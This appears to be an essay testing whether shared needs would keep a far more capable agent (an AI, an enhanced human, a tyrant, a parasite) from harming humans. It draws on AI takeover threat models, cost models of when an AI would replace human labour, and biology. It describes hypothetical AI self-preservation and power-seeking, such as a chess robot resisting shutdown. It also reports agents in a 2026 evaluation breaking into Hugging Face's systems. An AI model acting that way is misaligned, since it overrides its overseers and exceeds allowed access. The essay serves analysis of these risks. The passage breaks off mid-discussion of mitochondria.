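# Whether shared needs keep a more capable agent's interests aligned with human interests

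## The argument from dependence and its premises

According to the argument from dependence, an agent much more capable than humans would still have reason not to harm them if it needed what they need, or needed the people themselves. An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, a state or an AI system. Most recent writing on the argument concerns AI, but it applies about as well to a king who needs his taxpayers as to a machine that needs its engineers.

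The intuition is clearest with a human being. Suppose one person were so much cleverer than everyone else that they could outwit any court or government. That person might lie and steal on a grand scale, but even without goodwill they would be unlikely to poison the atmosphere, because they need to breathe too. The English novelist Samuel Butler applied the same reasoning to machines in 1863, in a line that Lo and Zhao (2026) use as the epigraph to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because machines depend on people for their existence, as people depend on "the lower animals".

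An obvious objection to the argument from dependence is that machines don't need many of the things humans need. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* gives oxygen and organic food as examples. A digital agent (an AI system that pursues goals and exists as software that can be copied between machines) seems to share few human needs of any kind. However, the scientist James Lovelock claimed that intelligent machines would need a cool Earth as much as people do. Whether a need is shared probably depends on the agent and the need, so it helps to lay the argument out in steps.

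1. The agent needs something, X.
2. Harming humans would endanger X.
3. The agent knows this.
4. The agent has no acceptable substitute for X.
5. So the agent has reason not to harm humans.

Premises 1 and 4 together amount to dependence, meaning that the agent needs something it cannot get, or cannot get as easily, in another way. They are listed separately because an agent can go on wanting X long after it has stopped needing humans for it. Premise 3 also assumes that the agent has a stake in the future, since otherwise knowing that X is in danger will not restrain it. AI Impacts, a research group that makes a version of the argument for present-day AI, concedes that its version applies only to systems with long-term goals. A system without such goals would also have less reason to seize control of anything, so this concession weakens the argument less than it may seem to. The conclusion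 is only that the agent has a reason for restraint, which other reasons can outweigh.

### What the agent might depend on

Three rather different things can stand in for X, and they protect people in different ways.

One kind of shared need is for a shared condition, meaning a state of the world that both the agent and humans require, such as breathable air or a range of temperatures. An agent that preserves such a condition for itself also preserves it for humans, without any bargain. But the shared need rules out only harms that work by damaging the condition. Needing breathable air gives the clever person a reason not to poison it, but no reason to avoid stabbing someone. The original intuition hides this gap in premise 2 because its example, poisoning the air, happens to harm the poisoner too.

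A shared need gives each agent less reason to avoid doing damage when many agents have that need, because each bears only a small part of the damage it does. People pollute the air, for example, even though they all need to breathe it. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem in a mathematical model of competing AI lineages (families of systems that descend from one another through training and redeployment). If one lineage spends resources on helping humans, and a thriving human population then supports every lineage, its competitors benefit without spending their own resources. All the lineages may therefore depend on humans without any of them gaining by treating humans well. In the model, natural selection favours helping only when humans direct their support to the systems that helped them.

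The agent may instead depend on humans as suppliers of labour, electricity, spare parts, taxes or soldiers. Present-day AI depends on people in this way. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants, that the specialised chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and that much of the knowledge needed to replace them is in the heads of engineers around the world. A system that killed everyone tomorrow would therefore also bring about its own end. This kind of dependence gives the agent a reason not to kill people by any means, not only by damaging an environment it shares with them, because it needs the people themselves. It also gives people leverage, because they can withhold what they supply, whereas they cannot withhold a shared resource such as the atmosphere. However, it protects only as many people as the supply requires, and it would end with self-sufficient AI,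 meaning AI systems that could maintain and multiply themselves, along with their machines and industry, if all humans died.

People also depend on one another to reproduce. A person who wants children needs someone to have them with, and a small group of very capable people who want a healthy line of descendants need a fairly large number of other people. Substitutes are conceivable here too. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) describes how laboratory-grown egg and sperm cells, combined with artificial wombs, would separate reproduction from existing human beings altogether. A digital agent already has less need of others to reproduce, since it can copy itself.

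### Interests and values

Dependence affects an agent's interests, which are easy to confuse with its values. An agent's interests are whatever would serve its goals in its circumstances, while its values are the things it wants for their own sake. Philosophers make the same distinction between final and instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sakes, and instrumental goals as whatever is useful for reaching them.

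Suppose a landlord heats a building through the winter only to keep the pipes from freezing. The tenants stay warm, and as long as the pipes could freeze, the landlord's interests and theirs agree completely. Then the landlord insulates the pipes and turns off the heating, which a landlord who cared about the tenants would have left on. The landlord's character hasn't changed. The reason for heating the building was instrumental, meaning that the heating served a further goal, and such a reason lapses when a better means to that goal appears.

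Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the same warning about AI. He imagines a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. If people arranged matters so that promoting human welfare was its best way to get more decimals, it would behave well. But if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it would behave after that point.

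Interests can still be a source of safety, and most commerce between strangers relies on them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs now face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disable the other even though both would lose heavily. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, which they argue would make peaceful trade the better choice by changing the incentives, without changing the AIs' values. According to Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans.

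Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and later Bostrom argued that most goals, whatever their content, give an agent reason to preserve itself and to acquire resources. If they are right, even an agent with strange or simple values could have many interests that conflict with human ones. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while switched off, so a sufficiently capable one has reason to resist being switched off. It also has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which would all help it play more chess. An agent that exists as software would still have reason to seek physical resources. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on *If Anyone Builds It*, the website that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this point by noting that humans dig giant pit mines even though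 they have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground.

An agent's desire to survive counts both for and against the argument from dependence. An agent that wants to survive has reason to look after whatever its survival requires, and the argument rests on this. But the agent has reason to stop depending on those things, since anyone who controls something it needs can threaten it. It also has a use for the land, energy and materials that people consume.

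Researchers disagree about how far real agents would act on such reasons. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare, and so would not rob a bank. Gallow observes that Bostrom is humble about what ends a superintelligence would have, but not at all humble about what means it would use. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that this predicts much, except about agents with a real chance at near-absolute power.

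Thorstad seems right that when an instrumental reason to protect people lapses, it does not follow that the agent harms them. Mohseni cites Barnett for the further idea that an AI which no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. But in the bank example, Thorstad's values provide the restraint, and relying on them abandons the argument from dependence, which was supposed to work whatever the agent cared about. Thorstad's evidence that AI systems have suitable scruples is also rather thin. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But Lo and Zhao report that in 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. A break-in is far less serious than disempowering humanity, but this one does suggest that a model's statements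 about means and ends are a weak guide to what agents do under pressure to score well.

### When a substitute pays

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose humans supply an agent with output worth 100 a year but use up resources worth 30 that the agent could otherwise have used. Keeping the humans yields a net 70 a year. Now suppose a substitute, such as a fleet of robots, could supply the same output at a running cost of r a year.

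| Running cost r | Yield with the substitute | Yield with humans | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 70 | keeps the humans |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | keeps the humans |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | is indifferent |
| 20 | 80 | 70 | replaces them |

The switch comes at r = 30, when the substitute costs the same as the humans. The humans are as productive at r = 20 as they were at r = 90, and they may have worked harder in the meantime. Their output is still worth more than three times their upkeep, but this does not prevent the switch.

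A one-off replacement cost delays the switch. If replacing the humans costs 100, then at r = 20 the agent saves 10 a year and needs ten years to recover the cost, so only a patient agent would switch. Doubt about whether the robots will work also delays the switch, and this is the strongest part of AI Impacts' case. If the robots at r = 20 would work with probability p and otherwise yield nothing, the agent gains by switching only if 80p exceeds 70. That requires p above 0.875, so a one-in-eight chance of failure is enough to protect the humans. An agent could reduce its doubt by testing the robots first, though AI Impacts thinks people would fairly easily notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacture.

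Mohseni's model generalises this comparison. Let x be the share of resources that humans receive, and let θ (theta) be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them, where θ = 0 means complete dependence and θ = 1 means complete independence. An AI that does not care about humans will grant them the share x only if 1 − x is greater than θ. In the example, x is 0.3, so the humans lose their share once θ passes 0.7, which again corresponds to r = 30. Mohseni adds a term for the damage that humans could do if relations broke down, which works like a changeover cost and moves the threshold in their favour. Mohseni then assumes, without proving it, that as AI becomes more capable, θ rises and this damage shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. The assumption is plausible because a large part of capability is finding ways to do things with fewer resources, so a much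 more capable agent is also the most likely to bring r down.

Economists reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts the principle but denies that it helps. A billionaire who can buy a cookie for less elsewhere will not pay $77 for it, even if eating it would bring more than $77 worth of enjoyment. Comparative advantage compares trade with no trade and assumes that both parties survive with their land and labour intact. It does not compare trading with a neighbour to taking the neighbour's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but the work often no longer covered the cost of their hay.

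The table rests on an assumption that favours Yudkowsky, that the agent must choose between the robots and the humans. If it could keep both and use the output of both, it would collect 80 plus 70 and have no motive to get rid of anyone. It would have to choose if inputs were scarce and both could use them. At r = 20, robots turn each unit of resources into 5 units of output, while humans manage about 3.3. Much therefore depends on whether people and machines compete for the same inputs. Noah Smith, an economics writer whom Mohseni discusses, expects well-paid human work to survive because computing power is limited, but makes an exception for a world in which energy converts readily into more computing. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post, holds that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and will therefore specialise and trade where horses could not. That may well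 describe the coming years, but a permanent guarantee would require some human product to stay cheaper forever than anything a much cleverer agent could devise. The post calls its own case plausible and supported by history, not a mathematical deduction.

Usefulness also falls short of dependence when it goes unused. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for human cleaners in the United States, but nobody has used ants for this work.

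### Three questions for every case

Anyone making the argument, whether about enhanced humans, parasites, governments or machines, therefore has to answer three questions. What exactly does the agent need? What could replace it, how easily and how soon? And if the need is real and lasting, does it protect people's existence, welfare or freedom?

People tend to skip the last of these, but an agent can keep people alive because it needs them and still leave them poor. In the row where r is 40, if people needed 50 of the 100, and not just 30, to be as well off as they were before the agent came along, the agent would not give them 50. That would leave it with 50, while using the robots would leave it with 60. It would give them 30, because that would leave it with 70. The humans would survive and go on working, but they would be worse off than if the agent had never existed. Mohseni stresses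 that such an arrangement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides, because bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if the bargaining failed.

Dependence can also protect welfare without protecting freedom. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and coauthors, traces much of what states do for their citizens to the states' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even an autocrat needs some popular acquiescence. But a need for labour is also a motive to stop labourers from leaving. Domestication is a settled version of this arrangement. *Are AIs like animals?* quotes a definition of it as growing out of a mutually beneficial relationship in which one species comes to manage the survival and reproduction of another. Butler's comparison with the lower animals is uncomfortable for the same reason. Humans do depend on cattle and chickens, and because of that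 dependence there are billions of chickens, most of which are kept in sheds.

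## Enhanced humans, who would still need air, food and other people

The argument from dependence looks strongest when the more capable agent is an enhanced human, a person whose intelligence has been raised far above today's range by biological means. Some of the people most worried about AI would much rather give humanity's hardest problems to enhanced humans than to machines, but their reasons have little to do with shared needs.

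### What enhancement would change and what it would leave alone

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the blogger TsviBT compares possible ways to create many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

TsviBT's preferred method is to make a baby from a cell whose genome contains many of the variants associated with a high IQ. Geneticists can add up the small effects of these variants into a score that explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that fraction, about 0.35, which the survey rounds down to a third. If a laboratory could produce a cell whose score was 10 standard deviations above average, the resulting child's IQ should be about 3.3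 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average. TsviBT wants seven standard deviations, so the rest would have to come from better scores or from unusually clever parents. The estimate also assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the range of people whose genes have been studied.

The main technical obstacle is that an embryo needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop normally, and nobody fully understands how to put them there. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but TsviBT optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, partly because adults are past the periods when the brain learns most readily.

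These methods leave the lungs and stomach unchanged, so an enhanced person would still need to breathe, eat and stay within a narrow range of temperatures. Such a person would also still have only one body, so the police could arrest them. However, these needs protect other people to very different degrees.

People share air and temperature, but a loaf that one person eats can't feed anyone else. Someone who needs food has a reason to keep farms working, but also a reason to take other people's harvest.

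An enhanced person would depend on ordinary adults for many years as a child. According to a comment on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, a forum post from March 2026, a newborn would take 20 to 25 years or more to become an active researcher. But this dependence ends when the child grows up. If the grown child still treats those adults well, the reason is affection or gratitude rather than need.

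Enhanced humans' need for partners to have children with may protect fewer people than it seems to. The AI researcher Beren Millidge estimates, very roughly, that each enhanced child might cost $100,000 once the technology was mature. A trillion dollars, which is about what companies are spending on data centres, would then pay for 10 million children a year, as many as are born in China. Members of a population that size could find partners among themselves and would not need unenhanced people to have children with.

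### The case for enhancement rests on shared brains

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced human researchers to solve the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems whose goals are safe for people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice when they were fooling themselves, well enough that they no longer expected an idea to work when it wouldn't. They also argue that these researchers would come "pre-aligned" because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, but they do not mention there that the researchers would also need the same air.

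*Biological superintelligence*, a forum post that makes a similar case, shows even more clearly that the argument doesn't rest on shared needs. The post claims that biological superintelligences avoid the alignment problem entirely, and it defines them as those whose functional architecture closely resembles that of the human brain, whether or not they are organic. This includes emulations, which are software copies of particular people's brains. Emulations don't breathe, so the claim can't depend on a shared need for air.

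One argument for enhancement does rest on something like a shared need. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), TsviBT assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI at least as broadly capable as a person) would kill everyone if anyone built it now. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, so if they were cleverer, they would realize sooner that they were building something that would kill them too, and they would stop. This is a version of the argument from dependence in which greater intelligence satisfies the third premise, that the agent knows about the danger. It works only because the supposed harm would also fall on the builder.

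TsviBT admits that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but argues that this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and that understanding makes dangers concrete. For example, people recoil from a needle just used on someone with HIV, although the virus is invisible, because they understand how infection works. A commenter on the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, objects that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The sequel also notes that people keep joining the field despite many warnings. The objection seems fairly strong, at least against modest enhancement. Perhaps people far cleverer than anyone alive would react differently, but nobody has any evidence about them.

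### Why enhanced humans might be harder to align

Sharing a brain design with other people also gives only limited assurance that enhanced humans would stay aligned with them. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Millidge argues that aligning enhanced humans would be at least as hard as aligning AI and probably harder.

His first reason is that everybody already knows humans have strong drives for self-preservation, status and power. Clever sociopaths can scheme for years and carry out coups, and even decent people tend to get worse when they acquire a lot of power or money.

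Millidge also thinks that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a child. Developers can choose what an AI learns from, read much of its reasoning, pause it, return it to an earlier saved state, and run copies of it through different experiments. Parents and teachers can do none of this, and children often conclude the opposite of what an authority tells them. Developers who got one AI right could also copy it, whereas success with one child doesn't carry over to the next.

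Selecting genes for kindness as well as intelligence might help, but Millidge doubts that anyone could do it reliably. Researchers would have to know how genes affect character in people far outside the normal range. There are hardly any such people to study, and each experiment would take about 20 years. Suppose a million of the 10 million children born in one year grew up to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Developers can retrain or delete an AI that behaves like this, but a decent society could do nothing comparable to those young adults.

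Most of this shows that enhanced humans would be hard to steer, but Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about the values those humans would start with. Most children grow up unwilling to murder anyone, even though their parents can't edit their brains. The disagreement is therefore about whether human values are good enough that enhanced humans would need little steering, and whether those values would survive enhancement and power.

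Millidge denies that humans are a special starting point. He thinks the morals people most admire are largely cultural and passed on through language, so language models can learn them too. But an agent can know what morality requires without caring about it, as the sociopaths he himself mentions do. His point about change over time is harder to answer. Most past societies would have considered today's values a disaster, and he sees no reason to expect enhanced people to keep the values their creators wanted.

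The two sides also imagine different people. Millidge imagines millions of people with IQs that might reach 300. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a small group, visibly altruistic from the start, whose intelligence rises slowly inside a well-designed institution. Even then, they call it reasonable to worry about a power grab. In the sequel, TsviBT assumes that nobody could restrict enhancement to good people, because trying would be impractical and ethically fraught. If so, the conditions that make the Yudkowsky and Soares plan look safe might not last beyond the first group.

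*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* comes closest to answering Millidge, though it does not mention him. It points out that people have some access to their own minds, so they can notice their values shifting and do something about it, and they might get better at this as they became more intelligent. The post suggests choosing people with long careers of helping others, interviewing their close friends, and enhancing them in groups so that nobody is the only superintelligent person. It concedes that most people are bad at keeping their values stable when they are newly powerful. Another difficulty is that introspection helps people keep whatever values they want to keep, so a vindictive person could use it to make sure they never softened.

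Choosing the right people to enhance would also be hard. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, recommend selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies in enhanced humans, with extreme caution about side effects. But they point out that most present tests for such traits are interviews and questionnaires, which an intelligent person can pass by lying. Psychologists also know most about the people with these traits who have been caught.

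### Four agents

We can more easily see what needs and motives each contribute if we imagine four agents, all much more capable than anyone alive, and ask what inside each one would restrain it.

| Agent | What would stop it poisoning the air | What would stop it enslaving a country |
|---|---|---|
| Kind enhanced human | its lungs and its conscience | its conscience |
| Cruel enhanced human | its lungs | nothing |
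| Emulation of a kind person | its conscience | its conscience |
| Digital agent with alien goals | nothing | nothing |

If the kind enhanced human turned cruel, people would have no protection against being enslaved, but they would still have some against poisoned air, because the enhanced human would need to breathe it too. If the same person stayed kind but became an emulation, that need would disappear, but conscience would still protect people from both harms. People's safety therefore depends mostly on the agent's motives, while the shared need for air helps protect the air if those motives are bad.

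In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, Ulrich says emulated people would mainly need electricity, material for hardware, and pressures and temperatures that don't crush or melt a computer chip. They would not need food or breathable air, and could live in the vacuum of space. Ulrich nevertheless expects them to get their energy and materials in ways that spare everyone else, for example from solar arrays and asteroids. He also reports Joe Strout's suggestion that emulated people might maintain sealed habitats for those who were still biological, if the Earth became too hot or too contaminated to live on. Doing this would meet none of their own needs, so Ulrich is relying entirely on their goodwill. He also says that they would not let the needs of biological people hold back their own progress.

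That goodwill might not survive the copying. TsviBT warns in a survey that emulation carries a much higher risk of distorted values than the other methods. The deep brain structures that have most to do with what people value are more varied than the cortex, and so harder to model accurately. Engineers would probably fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. A copy of a kind person could therefore be brilliant but slightly wrong in ways that nobody noticed. If its conscience failed, a shared need such as air would be a useful second line of defence, but an emulation has no such need.

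In the table, the cruel enhanced human counts as safer than the alien digital agent because the human at least has a reason to leave the air alone. That is true if the only question is whether people survive. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that humans are more likely than AIs to act from sadism or revenge, and that those who seize power are likely to be worse than average. A sadist needs other people as victims and so has a reason to keep them alive, but they might be better off if the sadist did not need them.

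In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough note, Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a human. He expects AIs to pursue goals that humans would recognise and broadly approve of, not alien ones, partly because developers reward them for being helpful and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. He accepts that the argument gets weaker if most training comes to reward only success at tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalls that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither side gives shared biological needs much of a role.

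### What tyrants needed

Tyrants are the closest thing to a real test, since they had enormous power over people with the same bodily needs as their own. Althaus and Baumann describe Hitler, Stalin and Mao as men who combined this power with personal cruelty. Stalin, for instance, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims.

Between 1958 and 1962, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's government took so much grain from the countryside that villagers starved. The historian Frank Dikötter puts the premature deaths at 45 million or more, while Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist who wrote a history of the famine, estimates 36 million. Mao needed food as much as any villager did, but only enough for himself, and he could go on eating while they starved.

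The shared need for food gave Germans one reason to kill when they invaded the Soviet Union. German planners in 1941 meant to feed their army and civilians with Soviet grain, and expected about 30 million people to starve as a result. They never carried out the whole plan, but the historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the German occupiers starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens.

There is some evidence that a shared condition can restrain even a tyrant. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was not pleased to hear that a nuclear chain reaction might set the Earth alight. Speer is not a very reliable witness, and Hitler never had a bomb, so his restraint was never tested. But the story fits the argument from dependence, since Hitler lived on the Earth too. The restraint depends on the tyrant having a future to protect. In March 1945, with the war lost and weeks left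 to live, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, transport and supplies.

Althaus and Baumann contrast the three dictators with leaders who also rose to power in rather autocratic systems but governed comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. All of these men had to eat and breathe, so their biological needs can't explain why some of them killed millions and others did not. Character may not explain the whole difference either, since Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that ideology and political instability may matter more, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Rulers also depend on their subjects for labour and taxes, but that need doesn't come from having the same kind of body, and automation might end it.

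Biology did protect people by making tyrants mortal, though this had nothing to do with needs. Death ended the rule of both Stalin and Mao. An enhanced tyrant would die too, unless they were clever enough to cure ageing or have themselves emulated. Althaus and Baumann list an immortal dictator among the worst outcomes they can imagine.

An enhanced human with bad motives would therefore have a strong reason not to make the planet uninhabitable, as long as they expected to keep living on it. They would have no such reason to avoid causing famine, slavery, massacre or any other harm that they could keep away from their own home. They would also lose their reason to keep the planet habitable if they could live in sealed habitats, like those that kind emulations might build to keep biological people alive on a ruined Earth.

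## Viruses, mitochondria and cancers: what dependence does in biology

Most parasites can't feed or reproduce without a host, yet they harm the hosts they depend on. Needing something is therefore not enough to make an organism spare it. According to *The evolution and expression of virulence* (Ebert and Bull, 2008), almost any level of virulence, the harm a parasite does to its host's survival or reproduction, can evolve. The paper reports that researchers have given up the older idea that diseases eventually become mild because a parasite that kills its host loses its home.

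Parasites are one kind of symbiont, an organism that lives in or on another. Other symbionts help their hosts, and some have lived inside them for so long that neither can survive alone. Because most symbionts have no minds, and therefore no goodwill, they show fairly clearly what dependence does by itself.

### Why a parasite harms a host it needs

While an infection lasts, it can start new ones. A parasite's success is therefore the rate at which it reaches new hosts multiplied by the time it has to do so. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain the standard formula for this. If hosts never recover, it becomes:

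R0 = β(α) / (μ + α)

R0 is the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population where no other host has the disease yet. Hosts die of other causes at rate μ, and the parasite adds α to that rate, so an infected host lives for 1/(μ + α) on average. The host infects others at rate β(α), which depends on α because a parasite that multiplies faster usually makes its host both more infectious and more likely to die.

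Suppose that β = 6√α and μ = 1 a year, so that an uninfected host lives for one year on average.

| Extra death rate α | New infections a year (β) | Average life of an infected host | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 year | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.8 years | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 years | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.2 years | 2.4 |

Raising α from 0.25 to 1 doubles the rate of infection and shortens the host's life by less than half, so the parasite spreads further. Raising it from 1 to 4 doubles the rate again but shortens the host's life by more than half, so the parasite spreads less. The most successful parasite in this example halves its host's life expectancy, and a completely harmless one would never spread.

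In every row of the table, the parasite needs a living host, but it needs any particular host only until it has infected others. In the argument from dependence, the next host counts as a substitute for the current one. An AI that needed human engineers might likewise not need any particular engineer, or anyone who wasn't an engineer.

Dependence restrains the parasite even less when the host is likely to die soon anyway, because the parasite has less to lose by killing it. With β = 6√α, the most successful α always equals μ, so if accidents and predators raised μ from 1 to 4, the most successful α would also rise from 1 to 4. A tyrant with only weeks to live similarly has less reason for restraint.

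So far the example has assumed that each host carries one strain of parasite. If two strains share a host, the faster-growing one takes more of what the host provides, while both suffer when the host dies. Frank (1996), in *Models of Parasite Virulence*, compares this to the overuse of a common resource. He finds that when β rises in proportion to α raised to the power s, the level of harm that evolution favours is

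α = sμ / (r − s)

where r measures how closely related the parasites in one host are. In the example, s is a half. If all the parasites in a host are identical, r = 1 and the formula gives α = 1, as before. If two partly related strains share the host and r = 0.75, it gives α = 2. Each infected host then causes about 2.8 new infections instead of 3, so the parasites harm their hosts more and spread less. If the two strains are unrelated, r = 0.5 and the formula sets no upper limit on harm at all. This result requires that each strain's spread depends on its own growth. If every strain gained equally from whatever made the host infectious, there would be no conflict between them. Lo and Zhao's competing AI lineages have a similar problem, because each bears only part of the cost of treating its human supporters badly.

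There is little direct evidence for the trade-off between spreading and keeping the host alive. Cressler and colleagues point out that few of the experiments meant to test it measured the death, transmission and recovery rates in the model. The model also predicts that parasites should be more harmful if they can survive for a long time outside a host, because they lose less when the host dies. A comparison of 16 parasites of the human respiratory tract found this pattern. The smallpox virus and the tuberculosis bacterium persist well outside the body and often kill, while the rhinoviruses that cause colds do neither. But a comparison of 16 viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli* found the opposite, and Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that had directly varied this route of transmission. Parasites probably become more harmful when they have a partial substitute for a living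 host, but nobody has shown this conclusively.

### When the host's offspring are the only way to spread

Influenza spreads horizontally, from one host to an unrelated one. Other symbionts spread vertically, from a host to its offspring. A symbiont that can spread only vertically can't replace its host with an unrelated one.

Suppose an infected host produces two infected offspring a year for as long as it lives, and μ is still 1. A harmless symbiont then reaches 2 offspring on average, compared with 1.6 at α = 0.25, 1 at α = 1 and 0.4 at α = 4. Harming the host now reduces the symbiont's transmission and brings it no benefit, so the best α is zero. A symbiont that helped its host have more offspring would do better still. But it would gain nothing by sparing an old animal that will have no more young, so this kind of dependence protects the host's reproduction more than the host itself.

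Biologists have tested this with phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The phage f1 and its close relative M13 are suitable because they don't kill the cells they infect. An infected cell keeps releasing new phages, and when it divides, its daughter cells usually inherit the infection. Experimenters can block one of these routes and leave the other open.

In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice grew bacteria infected with f1 phages that carried an antibiotic resistance gene. In some cultures they blocked infectious spread, so that a phage could multiply only as fast as the bacteria carrying it. In others they let the phages infect new cells. Selection favoured phages that were better for the bacteria when infection was blocked, and worse for them when it was allowed. In a 1992 follow-up, Bull and Molineux found that some phages that could spread only when their host bacteria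 divided had stopped producing new viruses. These phages had lost parts of their DNA, or their DNA had become part of the bacterial chromosome.

In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) alternated how all their f1 phages spread. In one phase the phages could pass only to daughter cells, and in the next they had to infect new cells to survive. The first phase lasted eight times as long in one set of cultures as in the other. The phages in the cultures with the shorter first phase had to infect new cells more often, and they evolved to produce more viruses and do more harm. This is fairly good evidence for the trade-off itself, because the benefit and the harm rose together.

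A similar experiment on a plant virus suggests that evolution towards harmlessness can be slow. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) passed three strains of cucumber mosaic virus through thale cress five times, either through the seeds, from plant to plant, or by each route in turn. They measured virulence as the share of seed weight a plant lost to infection. Passage through seeds reduced this loss from 75% to 58% in one strain and from 76% to 60% in another. The third strain's fall from 68% to 60% was not statistically significant. Passage from plant to plant barely changed virulence.

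Even the milder viruses reduced these plants' seed production by more than half. Pagán and colleagues found a loss of only about a third in plants descended from those that had carried the virus for five generations. Part of the improvement therefore came from the plants, which had evolved to cope with the infection. The same change made them less resistant to the original viruses.

One study of M13 is harder to reconcile with the theory. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, grew infected bacteria in small wells and moved a sample to fresh medium 20 times. They varied the share of bacteria that were new and uninfected at the start of each round: none, about 1%, about half, or all. Each treatment had 18 wells, and another 18 held bacteria without the virus. The phages that met only new bacteria showed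 no measurable change, although according to the theory they should have become the most harmful, because they had to infect new hosts in every round.

The phages in the other three treatments did change. The bacteria that evolved with them grew faster than bacteria that had evolved without any virus, but the same phages harmed the original strain. A symbiont that is safe for the hosts it evolved with can therefore still endanger others of the same species.

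A referee in PeerJ's *Review History* called the M13 study's results difficult to interpret. The original phage unexpectedly helped bacteria grow in these wells, so there was little harm to begin with. The bacteria also evolved in three of the treatments, whereas the experimenters replaced them every round in the fourth. Shapiro and colleagues accept that their design can't fully separate these influences. Cressler and colleagues consider the wider evidence that vertical transmission reduces virulence to be strong, and one puzzling experiment probably doesn't change that.

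The M13 experiment is better evidence of another weakness of complete dependence, which is that the dependent organism can die out. The phage disappeared from 15 of the 18 wells to which the experimenters added no new bacteria, even though it had been good for its hosts. Some daughter cells fail to inherit the virus by chance, and the virus can't make up the loss without enough new hosts to infect. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that a helpful phage could die out in this way even if more than 90% of infected cells kept it. Because of this risk, theory predicts that purely vertical transmission, the arrangement that protects a host most, should be very rare, and almost all parasites that pass from parent to offspring can also spread horizontally.

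### Conflict between permanent partners

Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that formed a lasting partnership with another kind of microbe well over a billion years ago. They can no longer live outside cells, and our cells can't do without them. But mitochondria have kept a few genes of their own. In most plants and animals, these genes pass only through the mother, which creates a conflict in plants that make both seeds and pollen.

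Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. Its mitochondrial genes enter only the first 100. Now suppose a mutation in the mitochondria stops the plant from making pollen, and the plant uses the resources it saves to make 10 more seeds. The mitochondrial genes now enter 110 seeds instead of 100, so the mutation tends to spread. An ordinary gene in the nucleus has a one-in-two chance of entering each seed the plant produces or fathers, so the mutation reduces the number of copies it leaves from about 100 to about 55.

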